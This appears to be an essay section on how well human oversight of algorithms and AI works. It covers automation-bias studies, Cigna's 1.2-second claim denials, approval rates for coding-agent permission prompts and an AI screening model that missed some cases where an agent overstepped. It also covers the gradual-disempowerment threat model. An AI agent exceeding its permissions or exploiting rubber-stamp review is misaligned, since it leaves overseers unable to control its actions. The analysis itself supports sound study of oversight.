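*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that either restrict fully automated decisions or require human discretion or meaningful human involvement. Green argues that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice and override good advice, and often add their own biases when they override it. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision, and the vendor can blame that human when something goes wrong.

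Green wanted agencies to justify an algorithm before using it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. In effect, this would shift the burden of proof from those who doubt human oversight to those who rely on it.

His second objection is harder to test than the first, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected without a human reviewer to point to. Under his remedy, a strict demand for evidence could keep out a system that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would assist, who are inconsistent and overworked too.

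### Experiments on deference to AI

Later experiments mostly support the claim that people defer too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
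| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time in the cases where a reviewer is supposed to be useful. Training does not reliably fix this. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians who had completed a course on using AI to receive either sound advice from a chatbot or advice with errors in three of six cases. Those given the flawed advice scored 73 percent on diagnosis, compared with 85 percent for the others.

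Both experiments included far more errors than a good medical AI would make. If anything, this high error rate should have made the doctors more suspicious than they would be at work, where a system may be right hundreds of times in a row.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that humans working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than the human alone when the human outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the human. Requiring human judgment may therefore improve decisions at first but make them worse once the software outperforms the reviewer. This matters less for rules meant to provide accountability.

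People can also share work with AI in better ways than approving its answers one by one. Swedish screening programs traditionally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In a trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used AI to send low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two. The radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. Few of the older mandates were ever studied this well. The trial supports cutting the second reader in most cases, but it did not test whether the first reader is needed, because a radiologist still read every image.

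### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known example of nominal review is Cigna's use of a simple program called PxDx to screen insurance claims. In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that PxDx compared tests and procedures with the diagnoses the insurer would pay for and flagged mismatches. Physicians then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

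Cigna called the article biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx only matched billing codes and did not use AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost services, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. The last point is fair, though a patient who receives an unexpected bill may avoid the next test. None of these points explains how a physician could exercise medical judgment in 1.2 seconds. If code matching was enough to decide the claim, a physician signed only because the rules required one.

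The cost of proper review explains the practice. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or $3.75 million if a physician's time is worth $150 an hour. At that rate, each quick signature cost about five cents, while a five-minute review would have cost $12.50, probably a large part of what some of the claims were worth.

California's 2024 law might not have stopped Cigna's denials, because a licensed physician did make each one. Arizona's requirement of individual review and independent judgment addresses the problem more directly, but a regulator would need records of how long each review took to enforce it. ProPublica got Cigna's figures from internal documents.

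### Approving an AI agent's actions

The behavior of software developers offers some evidence of what people do when no law requires human review. AI agents that write code normally ask permission before running a command or changing a file. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that people who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 percent.

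Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic took this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is reasonable, but the study compared different people at different stages, so those who stayed for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Programmers can also undo most mistakes, unlike a patient who has taken the wrong drug.

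Anthropic said in March 2026 that users approved 93 percent of permission requests from its AI agent. Most requests are harmless, so the high rate does not prove that users were careless, but it makes careful reading feel like a waste of time. The company responded with a mode in which another AI model takes over part of the review, screening the agent's actions and blocking those that look dangerous. In a small test on real cases where an agent had gone too far, the screening model missed 17 percent. There is no comparable figure for tired humans, so it is hard to say whether the change made the agent less safe.

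### How long the requirements will last

Some writers expect rules and liability to keep people in paid roles for a long time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They think businesses will want this even without regulation, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly errors. In their view, regulation can and should reinforce it. In the magazine Works in Progress, Deena Mousa (2025) gave the example of radiologists. AI had matched them on some benchmark tests for years, yet American programs offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. She pointed to regulators' higher standards for software that works alone, insurers' reluctance to cover it, and the many things radiologists do besides reading scans.

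Others expect human control to become a formality or disappear. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that companies and governments that keep humans involved will lose out to competitors that don't, because humans are slower and more expensive. In the paper's view, each step is reasonable for whoever takes it, and people lose influence without anyone deciding that they should. It also expects the law to become a weaker safeguard, because a state that depends less on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them.

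The cost of finding an error supports the second group. Suppose a reviewer costs $5 per decision and catches half of the software's mistakes. Each mistake caught costs $500 if the software is wrong 2 percent of the time, and $10,000 if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. Better software therefore makes review harder to justify on safety grounds alone, even if the reviewer stays just as alert.

But the same costs suggest that a review requirement could last as a formality, because few companies would spend money lobbying against a signature that costs five cents. They may even want to keep the requirement. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator absorbs the blame when a system that the operator barely controlled fails, which protects the company that designed the system.

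When human review becomes a formality, whether the rule has failed depends on its purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine purposes a human can serve in an automated system, from correcting errors to preserving jobs, and criticizes lawmakers for seldom saying which they want. A rule meant to preserve jobs can succeed even if the reviewer approves everything, though the employer may later realize that one person can do this for the whole department. No AI rule in the table sets a supervision ratio or a minimum time per case.

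Records would help settle which forecast is right. The ICO draft tells organizations to record how a human was involved in each decision. If those records included the time spent and the share of decisions reversed, regulators could see whether review was becoming faster and rarer while the software stayed the same. A falling reversal rate alone could mean either that the software had improved or that reviewers had stopped checking its output.
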